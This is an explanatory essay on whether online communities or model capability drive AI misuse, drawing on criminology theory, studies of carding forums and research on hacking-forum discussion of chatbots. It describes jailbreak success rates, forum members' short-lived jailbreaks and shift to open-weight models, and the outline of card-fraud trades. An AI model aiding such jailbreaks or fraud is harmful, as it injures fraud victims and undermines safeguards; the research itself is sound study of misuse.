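# How online communities and model capability each drive the spread of AI misuse

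## Model capability, know-how and learning from others

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm or defraud other people. Fraudsters use chatbots to write to their victims, hackers ask chatbots for code, and some people use image generators to make sexual pictures of classmates or strangers. Few of them build their own models. They use the same ones as everybody else, either a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Late in 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If everyone has access to much the same models, why do some groups start misusing them quickly and others hardly at all?

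Safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account rules that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, do not explain the difference, because they apply to everyone equally. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In tests that the same panel cites, sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. People who run an open-weight model at home can also change the model, often with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adapts an image or text model to a subject at low cost. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. For GPT-3, a large language model of the time, this reduced the number of parameters to train by a factor of up to 10,000. These methods are available to anyone who has heard of them and can make them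 work.

The claim that communities matter has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, model capability (what an AI model can do for anyone who asks competently) is necessary for AI misuse but not sufficient. In the strong version, once capability is widely available, communities determine who misuses it and how much.

The weak version is hard to deny as a general statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel's next full edition, similarly attributes risk to a model's interactions with people, organisations and other technologies as well as to the model in isolation. Still, the claim can fail in particular cases. If a beginner can produce a harm by typing a plain request into a public app, without skill or contacts, then capability and access were enough. The model, in turn, is necessary only for the AI-assisted form of a crime, since hacking and card fraud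 both flourished before chatbots.

The strong version is riskier and more interesting, but it applies only to capabilities that more than a few people hold. For those capabilities, it implies that two groups with the same model and the same motives, but different communities around them, will have very different amounts of misuse. A jump in misuse after each new model among people who belonged to no community would count against it. It also has a selection problem. People who join a forum for carding (the trade in stolen payment-card data and its fraudulent use) have often already decided to offend, so a higher rate of offending among members does not show that the forum caused it.

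### Uplift

Uplift is the usual measure for comparing a model's contribution with a community's. It is how much a given source of help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

uplift = P(success with the help) − P(success without it)

A model's uplift depends as much on how often a person would succeed without it as on how often they succeed with it. In an invented example, a novice who wants to do something harmful but lacks the skill succeeds 5 times in 100 with only a search engine, 15 times with a model, 20 times with a forum, and 60 times with both model and forum. The model's uplift is then 10 percentage points for a novice working alone and 40 for a forum member. If the forum alone instead brought success 55 times in 100, the model would add only 5 points for the member, because the forum would already have taught most of what the model could offer. Model and community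 are complements in the first case and substitutes in the second. In both cases, the model's contribution depends on whether the novice has the forum, so dividing the credit between them requires some kind of formal model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, marginal risk, for how much releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Marginal risk and uplift can differ because uplift concerns one person who is already trying to cause harm, while the harm to a society also depends on how many people try. An online community can raise that number without making anyone more likely to succeed.

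### What a manual leaves out

Know-how is practical knowledge of how to get a result, such as which tool to choose, which step comes first, and what to do when something breaks. Much of it is easy to write down. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by practice or from another person. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who held that "we can know more than we can tell".

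A lack of tacit knowledge can slow even professionals. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied attempts to repeat roughly 20-year-old Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a figure for how slowly a vibrating crystal loses its energy. Western scientists repeated them only in the summer of 1999, after several years of effort, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

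Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applied the argument to political violence. Kenney argued that the internet spreads what the Greeks called techne well, but spreads mētis badly. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that can be written down as explicit steps, while mētis is practical, local knowledge that comes from doing the thing. This challenged an assumption many people held at the time, that terrorists could train from online manuals without attending camps.

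Kenney's evidence came from five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, including interviews with militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials. His summary, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), compares two British plots. The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 had far more schooling than the petty criminals who had killed 56 people in London two years earlier, but less of the relevant skill. The September 11 plot shows that mētis is also local. Two of the hijackers were veterans of training camps and the war in Bosnia, yet they could barely rent a flat in California, let alone train as pilots. The men who took over as pilots had lived in Germany for years. Would-be attackers also need to practise to become competent, which risks drawing the attention of neighbours and police.

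Secrecy makes it harder to learn from others. According to Kenney's earlier study for the US Justice Department, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), militants learned mostly through hands-on training from other militants, and conspiracies that kept their members apart for safety also kept novices away from the people who could have taught them. An open web forum avoids this problem, but anyone can read it, including investigators.

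How far does this carry over to AI? Less far than it first appears, I would not say nowhere.

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can read an error message and suggest a fix, and fixing failed attempts is a large part of know-how. Someone practising on a home computer with an open-weight model can also fail two hundred times in an evening without alarming anyone. Kenney's argument is therefore stronger for crimes with a physical component than for those committed entirely on a computer.

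Newer evidence suggests that software can also extract some of this tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied maths tutoring, a harmless subject with a clear gap between experts and beginners. They had 700 real conversations, each ending in a pupil's mistake, with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. From such conversations, GPT-4o wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then gave 456 people with no maths tutoring experience either one of several sets of guidance or none, and asked them to respond to pupils' mistakes. Guidance that GPT-4o drew from the conversations narrowed the gap to the experts more than guidance that experts had put into words themselves.

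The result counts against any simple rule that tacit knowledge needs a human teacher, but the task was entirely written, and the model mainly learned how experts communicate their replies. It also needed records of experts at work. For many crimes, the closest thing to such a record is a forum archive, full of failed attempts and other people's corrections, so a model that replaced the community as a teacher might still depend on what the community had written.

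### Learning from associates

People learn justifications from each other as well as skills. In the 1940s the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland proposed that people learn crime as they learn other things, by communicating with others. The textbook chapter *Learning Theories* lists his nine propositions, one of which is that people learn both techniques, which may be complicated or very simple, and the motives and justifications that go with them. By this account, a newcomer to a fraud forum picks up a method and the view that banks refund the victims and nobody really gets hurt.

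Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers reworked the theory in 1966, and by 1998 Akers had developed it into its final form, social learning theory. *Learning Theories* lists four components. Differential association refers to the people someone associates with. Definitions are attitudes that mark an act as acceptable or wrong. Differential reinforcement is the balance of reward and punishment, received or expected, and imitation is copying what others do. In a community that makes sexual deepfakes (AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent), praise for a posted image is reinforcement, and the image is an example for others to imitate.

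Sutherland thought that people learn criminal behavior mainly in intimate personal groups. An online board of strangers using false names may not be such a group, and its influence on readers needs to be tested empirically, as does the influence of chatbots. A chatbot can pass on a technique, but a well-safeguarded one will also output a warning that the plan is wrong, and people may not find praise from software as rewarding as praise from peers.

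*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) raises a different objection, that social learning theory is less useful for cybercrime than for street crime and drug use. The theory sorts people into deviant and conforming, which works reasonably well where methods change slowly, but in cybercrime attackers and defenders keep changing their methods in response to each other. The theory can explain why someone becomes a fraudster, but not why fraudsters take up one new tool and ignore another.

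### How a new practice spreads

Dupont and colleagues address that question using the American sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of the diffusion of innovations, which dates from the early 1960s. Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a population over time. Rogers divided each person's decision into five stages, and the forum conversations they collected in 2025 include examples of several.

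1. Knowledge: a member of the hacking forum XSS hears of a tool called "darkGPT" and asks where to find it.
2. Persuasion: another member replies that it sounds suspicious, like marketing aimed at newcomers.
3. Decision: the person tries such a tool, or watches others try it, and adopts or rejects it.
4. Implementation: a developer puts a language model to work on scam telephone calls and asks other members how to make it respond faster.
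5. Confirmation: the user adapts the tool to new purposes, which Rogers called re-invention, or gives up and goes back to the old scripts.

Other people play a part in nearly every stage, most of all persuasion. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Panas and Ninni, which found that personal communication had swayed 80% of the university students who took up illegal music downloading.

How fast an innovation spreads depends on five attributes, and Rogers meant the attributes as potential users perceive them.

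- Relative advantage is the gain over what people already do. A scammer who writes the victim's language badly gains more from a chatbot than one with a native command of it.
- Compatibility is the fit with existing needs and values. Hackers who take pride in their own code may despise generated code, while a spammer has no such pride to hurt.
- Complexity is how hard the thing is to understand and use. Older face-swap programs demanded real technical expertise, and according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, newer image models greatly widened the scope and scale of sexual deepfakes.
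- Triability is the chance to experiment first. A free account or a downloadable model lets a curious person try without paying or asking anyone.
- Observability is how visible the results are. An image posted in a thread shows at once what a tool can do, whereas a successful fraudster has every reason to keep quiet.

Groups with the same model may behave so differently because they perceive the innovation differently. The framework does not favour either side of the argument. A better model changes relative advantage and complexity directly, without a forum. A community changes complexity too, by writing guides, and it has a lot of control over observability.

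Rogers also grouped adopters by how early they adopt: innovators (2.5% of the population), early adopters (13.5%), an early and a late majority (34% each) and laggards (16%). These percentages are only indicative. Total adoption over time follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep, so low adoption may mean that a practice is failing or just that it is new.

### What a forum supplies

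A forum can give its members six things that bear on AI misuse, and a chatbot could replace some of them in principle.

| What a forum supplies | Typical form | Could a chatbot replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Guides and tutorials | Yes, where safeguards allow |
| Personal help | Answers to questions, help with failures, mentoring | Largely |
| Tools | Altered models, LoRAs, scripts, paid services | Partly |
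| Access | Stolen accounts, sellers, buyers, private channels | No |
| Trust between strangers | Reputation, vetting, payment through a middleman | No |
| Belonging | Recognition, shared identity, company | Doubtful |

Instruction and personal help tend to come from the same people. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied sexual deepfake communities on 4chan and Reddit and called members who share resources and answer requests for them "educators". Besides providing tutorials, these educators help newcomers solve problems and follow up afterwards. A capable chatbot can do much of this at any hour and without treating beginners with contempt. It is weaker on what worked last week and what has stopped working, the local and quickly outdated knowledge that Kenney called mētis.

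Whether a chatbot can replace a forum as a source of tools depends on the tool. A chatbot can write a script, but it doesn't provide a tested product with a seller who fixes it. Forums also offer cybercrime-as-a-service, in which sellers provide the result of a criminal tool along with support, so the buyer needs little skill and may never learn any.

Access and trust depend on other people, because a chatbot can explain a payment arrangement to two parties but cannot vouch for either of them. Dupont and colleagues describe adversaries as plentiful and trust as scarce, with elite forums admitting members only by invitation or after strict vetting. One user in their data offered $120 an hour for help setting up a model, with the money in escrow, held by a third party until the work was done.

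It is harder to judge whether AI could replace the sense of belonging that a community provides. Chatbots that simulate a personal relationship already exist, so they might substitute for company. But Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that members of the hacking forums still want other people and shun the idea of talking with an AI.

A chatbot also mostly responds to questions, and a person who has never heard of a scheme will not ask about it. Anyone who opens a forum, however, can see what other members are trying. This difference matters at Rogers's knowledge stage, before the person has formed any plan for which a model could provide uplift.

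## Carding forums and how card fraud was taught before generative AI

Carding became an international trade long before generative AI. Early forums such as ShadowCrew and CarderPlanet were active between 2001 and 2004. *Deviating from the cybercriminal script*, van Hardeveld's (2018) doctoral thesis on how carders make decisions, quotes European Central Bank figures showing that fraud committed without the physical card cost the single euro payments area €958 million in 2013, about two-thirds of all its card fraud. In Britain, losses from this type of fraud rose from £398.2 million in 2015 to £432.3 million in 2016.

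Carding can therefore serve as a rough baseline for how far a skilled crime spreads when people learn it from each other, without generative AI. It is rough partly because more payments moved online over the same years and chip cards made counterfeit cards less useful, so fraud without the physical card would probably have grown even if no forum had existed. The main studies also did not measure how much forums helped novices. Researchers instead counted guides, read court files and talked to police officers, prisoners and a few active offenders.

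### Who does what

Card fraud involves at least four jobs. One person obtains the card data, for instance by breaking into a company's systems or tricking cardholders. Another sells the data, a third buys things with it, and a fourth turns the goods or balances into money that is hard to trace. Thieves often sell the data because they have more card numbers than a small group could use without attracting attention. Some hackers can break into systems on their own, but according to *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (2020), a chapter on how cybercriminals cooperate, crimes committed for money require several people with different knowledge and skills.

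A forum can spread carding without teaching anyone the whole process, because newcomers can pay for whatever part they lack. An Australian police officer told Hutchings (2014, *Crime from the keyboard*) that a would-be fraudster who cannot write a fake bank page can pay one person to write it, another to host it and a third to collect the money. *A crime script analysis of the online stolen data market* (Hutchings and Holt, 2015) quotes a reseller of fraudulently bought goods who kept half the proceeds and a launderer who charged 25% to 30%. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) points out that such outsourcing lowers the barrier to entry for aspiring criminals.

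According to *Carding in 2025*, by the security company F-Secure, stealing card data can be fairly easy, but using it is far more difficult because fraud checks quickly flag or block the purchases. Carders therefore still have much to learn, and older instructions may stop working as the checks change.

### Guides

Hutchings and Holt measured how much teaching took place in view of other members, using 1,889 exchanges from 13 forums. Ten of the forums were in Russian and three in English, and the posts dated from 2007 to early 2012. Eight forums were open to anyone, and five required registration but not an invitation.

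| Form of teaching or learning | Number found | Forums |
|---|---|---|
| Free guides to anonymity and security | 15 | 5 |
| Adverts for paid tutoring | 10 | 5 |
| Sellers offering buyers technical support | 4 | 2 |
| People asking for specialist knowledge | 33 | 7 |
| People offering themselves as apprentices | 2 | 2 |

Members also posted glossaries of trade slang, guides to bargaining with sellers, and a lot of unsolicited advice, most of it critical. The counts are small, and they are probably too low because Hutchings and Holt drew their threads from the carding and sales sections of the forums and could not see private messages, where members presumably gave much of the personal help.

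Some of the advice was wrong, such as one advert's claim that American passports contain GPS receivers. Members also ignored sound advice and kept using the messaging service ICQ after others had raised concerns about its security.

Van Hardeveld selected 25 carding guides from a thread he found in late 2015 on the forum of a cryptomarket, an online black market that runs on an anonymity network and takes payment in cryptocurrency. A member had collected leaked guides there because newcomers were still paying high prices for texts that were free elsewhere. Beginners' guides like these generally sold for less than $100, while guides to specialised, lucrative methods could cost several thousand dollars and sometimes came with personal training. A senior member would test such a method before its author could sell it to ordinary members.

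He reconstructed a six-stage sequence from the 25 guides: getting to know the market, hiding one's identity, buying card data, choosing where to use it, turning it into goods or money, and maintaining one's security and reputation afterwards. The stages were broadly the same across the guides, but the details differed, and according to one guide there were hundreds of ways to cash out a card.

Van Hardeveld, Webber and O'Hara (2016) concluded in *Discovering credit card fraud methods in online tutorials* that carders who followed online tutorials meticulously would leave the police few chances to intercept them, but that deviations were not uncommon. In the thesis, van Hardeveld attributes these deviations to habit, overconfidence and laziness, among other things. Security steps get in the way of making money, so carders skip them, much as office workers write down passwords they are supposed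 to memorise.

Van Hardeveld's explanation is second-hand, because he interviewed police officers, bankers and security specialists instead of carders. It is also unclear how many people read the 25 guides or who wrote some of them, and the expensive guides may have contained better methods. Still, if he is right, some carders fail because they lack discipline, even though they already know what to do, and clearer instructions from a person or a chatbot would not help them much.

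### Mentors, courses and friends

An author can write a guide once for many readers, but a mentor has to spend time with each learner. Hutchings found examples of both. Her evidence comes from 54 court cases in four countries and interviews with 15 Australian police officers and seven current or former offenders. All seven offenders were hackers and only two were also fraudsters, so their interviews cover carding only in part.

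One of the two, aged 27, said he had taught between 25 and 40 people to hack and had been in contact with about 200 people through three trading groups. People also taught each other face to face. Four or five students at one university worked together to steal other students' passwords in the computer labs, and about 30 people probably knew about it eventually.

An 18-year-old former hacker worked alone but had learned by talking to people on an image board who shared their experiences. Only 11 of the 54 offenders in the court files belonged to a group of three or more, but his case suggests that even those who offended alone may have learned from others.

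Officers said that beginners learned online by posting what was not working and what they had already tried, and other members would talk them through the problem. One officer contrasted this with armed robbery, which a beginner can't easily learn by asking strangers in the street.

Experienced carders did not always have the patience to teach beginners. One guide in Hutchings and Holt's sample told novices never to message working carders for help, because nearly all of them would want to block the sender. That may be why some beginners offered something in return. One wrote "I am a zero" and promised the income from his work to whoever trained him.

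Paid courses fell between guides and mentoring, since one instructor could teach many people and still answer questions. SecurityWeek described courses with webinars, instructors and reading material. Help Net Security's *Assessing the habits and tactics of organized credit card fraud gangs* covers research by the security company Digital Shadows into one such course. Rick Holland, a vice-president at the company, suggested the training might be a reaction to card companies' improved anti-fraud measures. He added that courses expose criminals' methods to the companies trying to stop them, which is equally true of public guides.

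The best-known evidence that mentors make criminals more successful comes from outside computer crime. In *Mentors and Criminal Achievement*, Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy (2006) interviewed 268 men in five federal prisons in Quebec about their backgrounds, contacts, crimes and earnings in the three years before prison. Of these men, 39% said a mentor had introduced them to a criminal environment. The mentors were on average 11.4 years older and tended to appear in the men's late adolescence or early adulthood, when most offenders are becoming less involved in crime.

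Morselli and colleagues studied two sides of criminal success, illegal earnings and experiences of imprisonment. Using regression and path analysis, which separates direct effects from those that pass through other factors, they found that having a mentor directly reduced imprisonment but affected earnings indirectly.

These results apply only loosely to carding forums. All the men were in prison, so the sample excludes anyone whose mentor had kept them out altogether. Successful criminals may also pick promising pupils, who would have done well anyway. The mentors were older acquaintances who stepped in where parents were absent, whereas two forum members may not know each other's age or name.

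It is also unclear what a mentor provides. Ouellet, Bouchard and Thomas (2022) observed in *The intangible benefits of criminal mentorship* that earlier studies had focused on indirect, tangible outcomes and revealed little about the direct benefits to the person mentored. Whether a chatbot could replace a mentor depends on what those benefits are.

Other evidence suggests that friends matter less in computer crime than in other crime. Social learning theory predicts that offenders will resemble the people around them. In the Netherlands, the criminologist Marleen Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues compared people who had committed computer crimes, such as hacking, with traditional offenders. The computer offenders' behaviour was less similar to that of the people closest to them. This is evidence against the idea that hackers learn from offending friends. It is only weak evidence against the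 influence of forums, because the people closest to a hacker may know nothing about the strangers with whom he trades advice, and because plenty of the work in carding is closer to ordinary fraud than to hacking.

### Why beginners get cheated

Strangers who trade advice can also lie, and carders call the cheats among them rippers. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio argued that rippers dominate any market open to all. They were writing about public chat channels where people advertised stolen data.

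The argument starts from the fact that a buyer cannot properly check stolen data before paying. The seller knows whether the card number is real, how much the account holds and how many others have already bought it, but the buyer has to take the seller's word for this.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed, using the example of used cars, how this kind of ignorance can destroy a market. In Herley and Florêncio's version, the quality of the goods, q, varies evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers will accept any price above q, and buyers would pay up to 3q/2 if they could see the quality. Every item could then find a buyer. But buyers cannot see it, so they have to go by the average. At a price p, only goods with a quality below p come onto the market, and their average quality is p/2. The most a buyer will pay for such goods is

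3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4

This is less than p, whatever p is, so nobody buys anything.

Card data did of course change hands, and Herley and Florêncio treated the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every deal. They illustrated it with an example. The typical fraud loss on a stolen card was about $350. If banks prevent 90% of fraud, a genuine card number is worth $35 to a criminal. Suppose that numbers sell for $3.50, that buyers insist on doubling their money, and that a share r of the numbers comes from rippers. Then

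35(1 − r) − 3.50 = 3.50

and r is 0.8, so four out of five numbers on sale are worthless. The 80% depends entirely on the assumptions. None of the market studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a single completed sale, so nobody could measure the real share.

A criminal who finds an honest partner can avoid the tax by dealing with that partner again. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the underground economy to split into two tiers. Organised gangs would trade among themselves and take most of the profit, leaving the open channels to newcomers, people with few skills or connections, and the rippers who preyed on them. They wrote that offers to help newcomers were almost always attempts to cheat or profit from them. Some ready-made kits for stealing passwords also secretly sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author. They compared sellers of kits and tutorials to the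 merchants who supplied the Klondike gold rush, when more than 100,000 people set out and fewer than 4,000 found any gold.

If Herley and Florêncio are right, a forum can be full of guides and eager beginners and still produce few competent carders. Counting posts or members would then greatly overstate how much the community teaches. The beginners could still do harm, however. Herley and Florêncio cite a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in only $2,731, while other people had to filter, store and delete the messages.

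### How forums made strangers trustworthy enough

On a chat channel, someone caught cheating carders could change names and start again. Van Hardeveld gives this as a reason carders moved to web forums. There, members could look up someone's old posts and ratings before dealing with them, and moderators could ban cheats.

Reviews were the simplest protection and the easiest to fake. Sellers gave discounts in return for praise, and moderators deleted reviews that looked suspicious. Some forums also had a moderator test a seller's goods, which took one to three days on one forum. Hutchings and Holt found no sign that any seller had ever failed such a test, so it may not have been very demanding. One forum with many complaints about rippers had no verified sellers, although moderators urged people to apply.

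Many sellers agreed to use escrow. According to *Russian Underground*, a research summary by the security company Trend Micro, escrow agents charged a commission of around 2% to 15% and also tested the goods. The buyer still had to trust the agent, and one member complained that a forum's agent had not replied for a month. Some later markets reduced this risk with payments that two of three parties had to approve, so the agent could not take the money alone.

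The most guarded groups controlled who could join. Police officers told Hutchings that some forums required an existing member to vouch for each newcomer, who probably had to commit crimes to earn that endorsement. Some hacker groups tested applicants by asking for a sample of code. Members also suspected that anyone who seemed to be online only during office hours might be a police officer.

These arrangements weaken Herley and Florêncio's argument as applied to well-run forums, although they did not make carders honest. They also extended to teaching. When a senior member tested an expensive method before it went on sale, the buyer got some assurance that it worked.

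One poster in Hutchings and Holt's sample, who claimed first-hand experience, thought it was an illusion that private forums had better methods for making money. He wrote that the main difference was "the contacts with people". This is one man's opinion, but it fits the rest of the evidence. By the early 2010s, basic instruction was easy to find and often free, while reliable partners were scarce. A chatbot that explains the basics of carding would mostly add to the instruction beginners could already get.

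### Carding lessons since ChatGPT

There is little published evidence on whether generative AI has changed how people learn carding. In 2025, F-Secure still described education as a major part of the trade, with carders sharing tutorials on using stolen cards and avoiding fraud checks, so chatbots had not replaced these guides by then. Chatbots may have changed how people write and use the guides, though. A carder could draft a guide with a chatbot or ask one to explain a confusing step, and neither would necessarily leave a trace on a forum.

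Repeating Hutchings and Holt's count on today's forums would be one way to test whether chatbots have taken over the teaching of beginners. If they have, basic questions and demand for cheap guides should have fallen, while card data, escrow and introductions should sell as well as before. A fall in questions would not be conclusive, however, because beginners may have moved to private messaging groups.

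## Hacking forums since the release of ChatGPT

Researchers have read what hacking forum members wrote about AI from the month ChatGPT came out, but nobody has done the same for carding. Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde released the largest such study in March 2026 and later extended it to July. They found that AI had given novices little help with hacking. It saved time for people who could already program, and it was adopted mainly for spam, social media bots and romance fraud.

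### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The University of Edinburgh's press release for the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, gives the size of the dataset as 100 million posts, a number that press reports often repeat. That is roughly the size of CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's database of more than 15 years of posts from underground forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with at least one matching post. The search returned 808,526 threads, 97,895 of which began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

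Many of those threads are probably not about AI, since people use words like "model" in other conversations too. For an overview, the researchers fitted a topic model, which sorts texts into topics without a preset list of subjects. It represented each thread's meaning as a string of numbers and grouped threads with similar numbers, with at least ten threads to a topic. The researchers judged 11 of the resulting 122 topics to be about AI. They never counted more than 100 threads a month in these topics, but that is an undercount, because the model assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards that one forum had set aside for AI.

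The topics are more useful for showing when members' interests changed. Members first discussed how well chatbots wrote and whether they could mass-produce articles. Jailbreaks became a common subject a few months later, followed by coding assistants and job losses.

A topic model doesn't show whether a tool worked for anyone, so two researchers read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics. An open-weight language model flagged the other 2,603 as apparently about vibe coding, which means asking a chatbot for software in plain language and paying little attention to the code. One of the two researchers also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

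About 80% of the threads the language model picked were relevant, but they were mostly long conversations about vibe coding, a fairly rare subject. Hughes and colleagues write that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. Some much more common uses of AI appeared only in the other samples.

### Why novices gained little

Someone who wants to break into websites without learning to program can get scripts and ready-made tools from a forum, often for free. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled members had little use for AI coding tools compared with these scripts. For these members, the forum was largely a substitute for the model. The finding may not apply to novices who have never found a forum, because the data include no such people.

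People who could already program did better. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts to sort his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most success stories similarly involved hobbies and legitimate jobs. Members who wrote criminal software with AI also mostly reported general improvements to their coding. The study found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability.

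Several members explained that a user who doesn't understand code cannot see which part broke or ask the chatbot the right question. A forum can teach this sort of know-how, but members did not always teach it to novices. When one member posted a method for hiding malware using an AI model, a more experienced member replied that a security analyst with opponents like this could work one hour a day.

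The forum members' testimony has weaknesses. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and experienced hackers may call AI a toy for beginners to protect their own status. Complaints from 2024 and 2025 about broken code apply to the models of those years, which were much weaker than today's.

### Where AI caught on

AI spread furthest in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so need volume. Forum members used chatbots to fill blogs with text for advertising money, or to write e-books on popular subjects, sometimes earning a few hundred dollars a week. When Google began showing AI summaries above its search results, fewer people clicked through to the blogs, and some owners responded by producing more blogs.

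People running social media bots used AI to write messages that varied more than stock ones, because platforms detect bots partly by their repetitive behaviour. Forum members had already learned a good deal about making automated accounts look human through years of trial and error before ChatGPT. This knowledge and the model complemented each other, because generated text was of little use to someone whose accounts the platform kept banning.

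Romance fraudsters used AI for messages, pictures and voices. One described answering victims in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, holding live deepfake video calls. He had built this up over time, paying first for a computer and then for software. Others were less hopeful. In a thread about computer-generated influencers, a member guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

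Fraudsters also complained that AI was hurting their business. They said victims had become warier of automated messages, and some lonely people now talked to companion chatbots instead. A few members concluded that the way to make money was to offer real human attention, and advised others to advertise it and charge more.

### Human company

Hughes and colleagues think other writers have exaggerated the role of criminal chatbots in teaching people to hack, because newcomers want company as much as knowledge. Some forum owners tried to revive falling interest by adding their own chatbots, and members objected. "Forums are inherently human," one wrote. (The researchers reworded all quotations to protect the people who posted them.) Members also complained about others who posted long AI-written explanations of basic concepts to build a reputation.

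The excitement about criminal chatbots was largely social. Forum users shared what a chatbot had told them, speculated about the future of hacking and asked for free access, but hardly anyone described learning a skill or finishing a working tool.

This is good evidence about forum members but weak evidence about whether chatbots can replace forums, because anyone content to learn alone from a chatbot had little reason to join a forum or stay on one. Members noticed an ageing membership and declining traffic, which some blamed on Google's AI summaries. That could mean some newcomers now learn elsewhere, although forum use had been falling since well before ChatGPT.

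### Safeguards as friction

In 2023, forum members could often jailbreak the main chatbots. By late 2024, they were complaining that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many moved to open-weight models, whose safeguards stay the same after download, so an old jailbreak keeps working. But these models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

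Hughes and colleagues did not expect to give AI companies much credit, but they found the evidence that safeguards worked compelling. Determined users could get past the safeguards, but having to do so repeatedly made it harder to build a large, reliable business on a jailbroken model. The researchers suggest tracking prices to measure this effect. In 2023, a forum member was selling sexual deepfakes for $1 each. Customers pay for such pictures partly because they cannot easily make their own, so a falling price could mean that safeguards are weakening, but it could equally mean that more sellers are competing.

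Forum users who fail to get working malware may not know whether safeguards or the model's limited ability was to blame, so their complaints can't be used to separate the two effects. The claim that jailbreaks stopped working within days is more convincing evidence that safeguards have an effect, because a model doesn't lose ability in a week. Hughes and colleagues recommend that companies keep working on safeguards.

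### Cybercrime as a small business

Hughes and colleagues borrow a model from Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) to explain why a useful tool might change so little. *Silicon den*, the paper that sets out the model, treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, the same group compared a cybercrime gang to a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits.

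The model has six stages. The examples here come from the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied.

1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Cheap chatbots and downloadable models met this condition for AI.
2. Barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment, keep people out. Ready-made scripts had lowered the skill barrier before AI arrived.
3. Pathways to scale turn an experiment into a business, as when a blogger begins to publish hundreds of generated pages.
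4. Bottlenecks hold growth back. Much of the work in cybercrime is dull administration, such as dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money.
5. Defenders are absent or ineffective. Generated messages can help here by disguising the patterns that spam filters look for.
6. Saturation sets a limit, because offenders compete for the same victims or resources. Romance fraudsters said they had reached it.

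Coding assistants make programming easier, but they may not help cybercrime businesses grow, because few of them were limited by a shortage of code. A model that could reliably run servers and handle customers might matter far more to cybercrime than one that writes better malware.

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In the modest one, which they call vibercrime, coding assistants bring more people into cybercrime and let each do more, but the main criminal businesses stay the same. The newcomers sell fragile products that they don't understand. In the extreme one, which they call the stand-alone complex (a name from the Japanese science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*), AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang. A single person could buy these agents as a package and live off the income.

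The researchers found traces of both vibercrime, in the routine use of coding assistants, and the stand-alone complex, in the battles between bot operators and platforms. Their judgement shifted slightly between versions of the paper. According to the abstract of the version that Hughes and colleagues presented at an economics workshop, even complaints about the rise of the "vibercriminal" might overstate the change. The abstract of the extended version omits that remark and describes disruptive adoption in logistics and automation, especially in bot farming and writing fraudulent messages. In both versions, the researchers considered AI of little value to novices.

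### The first half of 2026

The extended study covers 175,290 threads from November 2022 to 10 July 2026. The 77,395 threads it adds appeared at a rate of about 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 in the original period. The database may have covered more forums by then, and the search still picked up threads with a single matching word, so the higher rate doesn't establish that interest in AI quadrupled.

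The main change came from January, when large numbers of members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing at about the same time. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that any business needs, whether legal or illegal. Novices complained that they still could not get anything useful out of it, and complaints about technical debt, the extra work that builds up from quick, badly organised code, became much more common.

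Members also asked for and advertised AI "skills", packaged instructions that an AI agent can load for a particular task. Agents mostly did routine administration and ran bots. Interest grew in farms of mobile phones, which help bot operators get around platforms' per-device limits.

Few people seemed to get rich from any of this. Members announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for them. Prices for software work fell, and some fraudsters topped up their income with low-paid manual jobs. If everyone on a forum gains the same ability at once, nobody gains an advantage over the others, although the victims may still be worse off.

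These findings have weaker support than those for the earlier period. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads in the 2026 sample, and only 27 came solely from the keyword and stratified samples. This part of the study therefore depends almost entirely on a selection method that had already proved misleading, and it may overstate how much of the forums' business involved AI coding.

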